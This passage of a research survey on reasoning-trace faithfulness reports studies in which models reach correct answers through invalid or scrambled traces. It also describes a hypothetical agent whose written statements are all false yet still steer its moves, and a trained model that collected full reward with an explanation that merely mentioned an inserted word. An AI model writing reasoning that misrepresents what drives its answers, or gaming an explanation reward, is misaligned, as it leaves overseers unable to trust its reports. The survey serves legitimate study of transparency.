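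A model can depend on its text even when the text is not a valid argument for the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with artificial maths problems. A typical problem lists facts about animals and their organs, then asks how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have in total. A program checks that every step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

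The researchers trained small language models only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid solution rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations looked sound on their own, with no arithmetic errors or undefined symbols. Their errors could be found only by checking them against the problem, and usually a step had used the wrong quantity. These models learned from examples, so a model can reach correct answers through invalid reasoning even without reinforcement learning.

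The researchers trained other models on solutions with scrambled sentences. When they scrambled the words in the first 10% of sentences, the models were as accurate as those trained on clean solutions, even on the longer problems, although none of the solutions they wrote passed the check. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the partly unreadable text still clearly helped, as the models solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for models trained to give only an answer.

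The text a model writes can also be useless. Models trained on solutions to unrelated problems wrote solutions that belonged to other problems, yet still answered 82% of problems within the training range. Models that wrote no solution answered 88%.

These findings are consistent with the trace-swapping test. Swapping shows whether the answer depends on the text, while the program shows whether the text is a correct argument in its ordinary meaning. A corridor agent, like the verbalizer with reversed meanings, might write "no key" whenever it holds the key, and go right whenever it has written "no key". Changing the words would change its move every time, even though everything it writes is false.

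This agent acts entirely through its text, so it would pass the test for mechanistic faithfulness, but it would fail the first behavioural check because its description doesn't match the scene. The argument by Foutter and colleagues that mechanistic faithfulness guarantees consistency therefore holds only if the policy uses words in their ordinary sense, and it may stop doing so if its wording drifts.

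What a trace leaves out can also mislead readers. Earlier researchers found that models solving these maths problems compute only the quantities a question requires, and took this as evidence of planning. It could equally suggest a good state abstraction that ignores irrelevant facts. But the example solutions also left out the irrelevant quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions that computed everything, only 40% of the models' solutions to problems with 15 operations contained nothing unnecessary, compared with 99.9% before. Since 38% of those problems had no unnecessary quantities to compute, the models almost always included some when there were any.

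### Training an agent to name what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward faithful explanations directly. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In the corridor, the experimenter would repaint the wall, and the agent should mention the colour only if repainting changes its move.

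The insertions were either random words, such as "secretly", or opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the model mentions it, measured on questions where half of the insertions change the answer. A model that mentions 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 20% of the others scores 0.6. The table gives scores on new questions from the kinds of task used in training.

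| Model | Training | Score on random words | Score on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama | Random words | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Opinions | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Qwen | None | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Qwen | Random words | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Qwen | Opinions | 0.21 | 0.61 |

Training worked well for the type of insertion it used and barely affected the other. The only visible transfer was in Llama, where training on opinions raised the score on random words from 0.05 to 0.18. The paper's discussion attributes this gain to training on random words, but its detailed results show only 0.06 in that direction. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the models trained on opinions scored 0.69 (Qwen) and 0.25 (Llama) for opinions, while no version scored much above 0.1 for random words.

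Even high scores should be interpreted cautiously, because the reward depends only on whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options changed the answer. One trained model then wrote that Remy would not worry about directions being "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, even though a reader could not tell from it that the word had changed the answer.

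The model also answers before it explains, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. At best, this training teaches a model to report what influenced its decisions, not to use its text to make them. Learning to detect an influence also didn't teach the model to report it. Cheah and colleagues trained other copies to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Those copies learned to answer correctly for familiar insertions, but still failed to mention the same influences in their explanations.

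Such training transfers weakly between types of insertion, which is the main obstacle to using it for transparency. If an insertion changes the answer, the experimenter already knows that the model distinguishes the two versions of the question, whether or not the explanation mentions the insertion. Faithful explanations would be most useful for influences nobody has thought to test, but these results give little reason to expect them in those cases.
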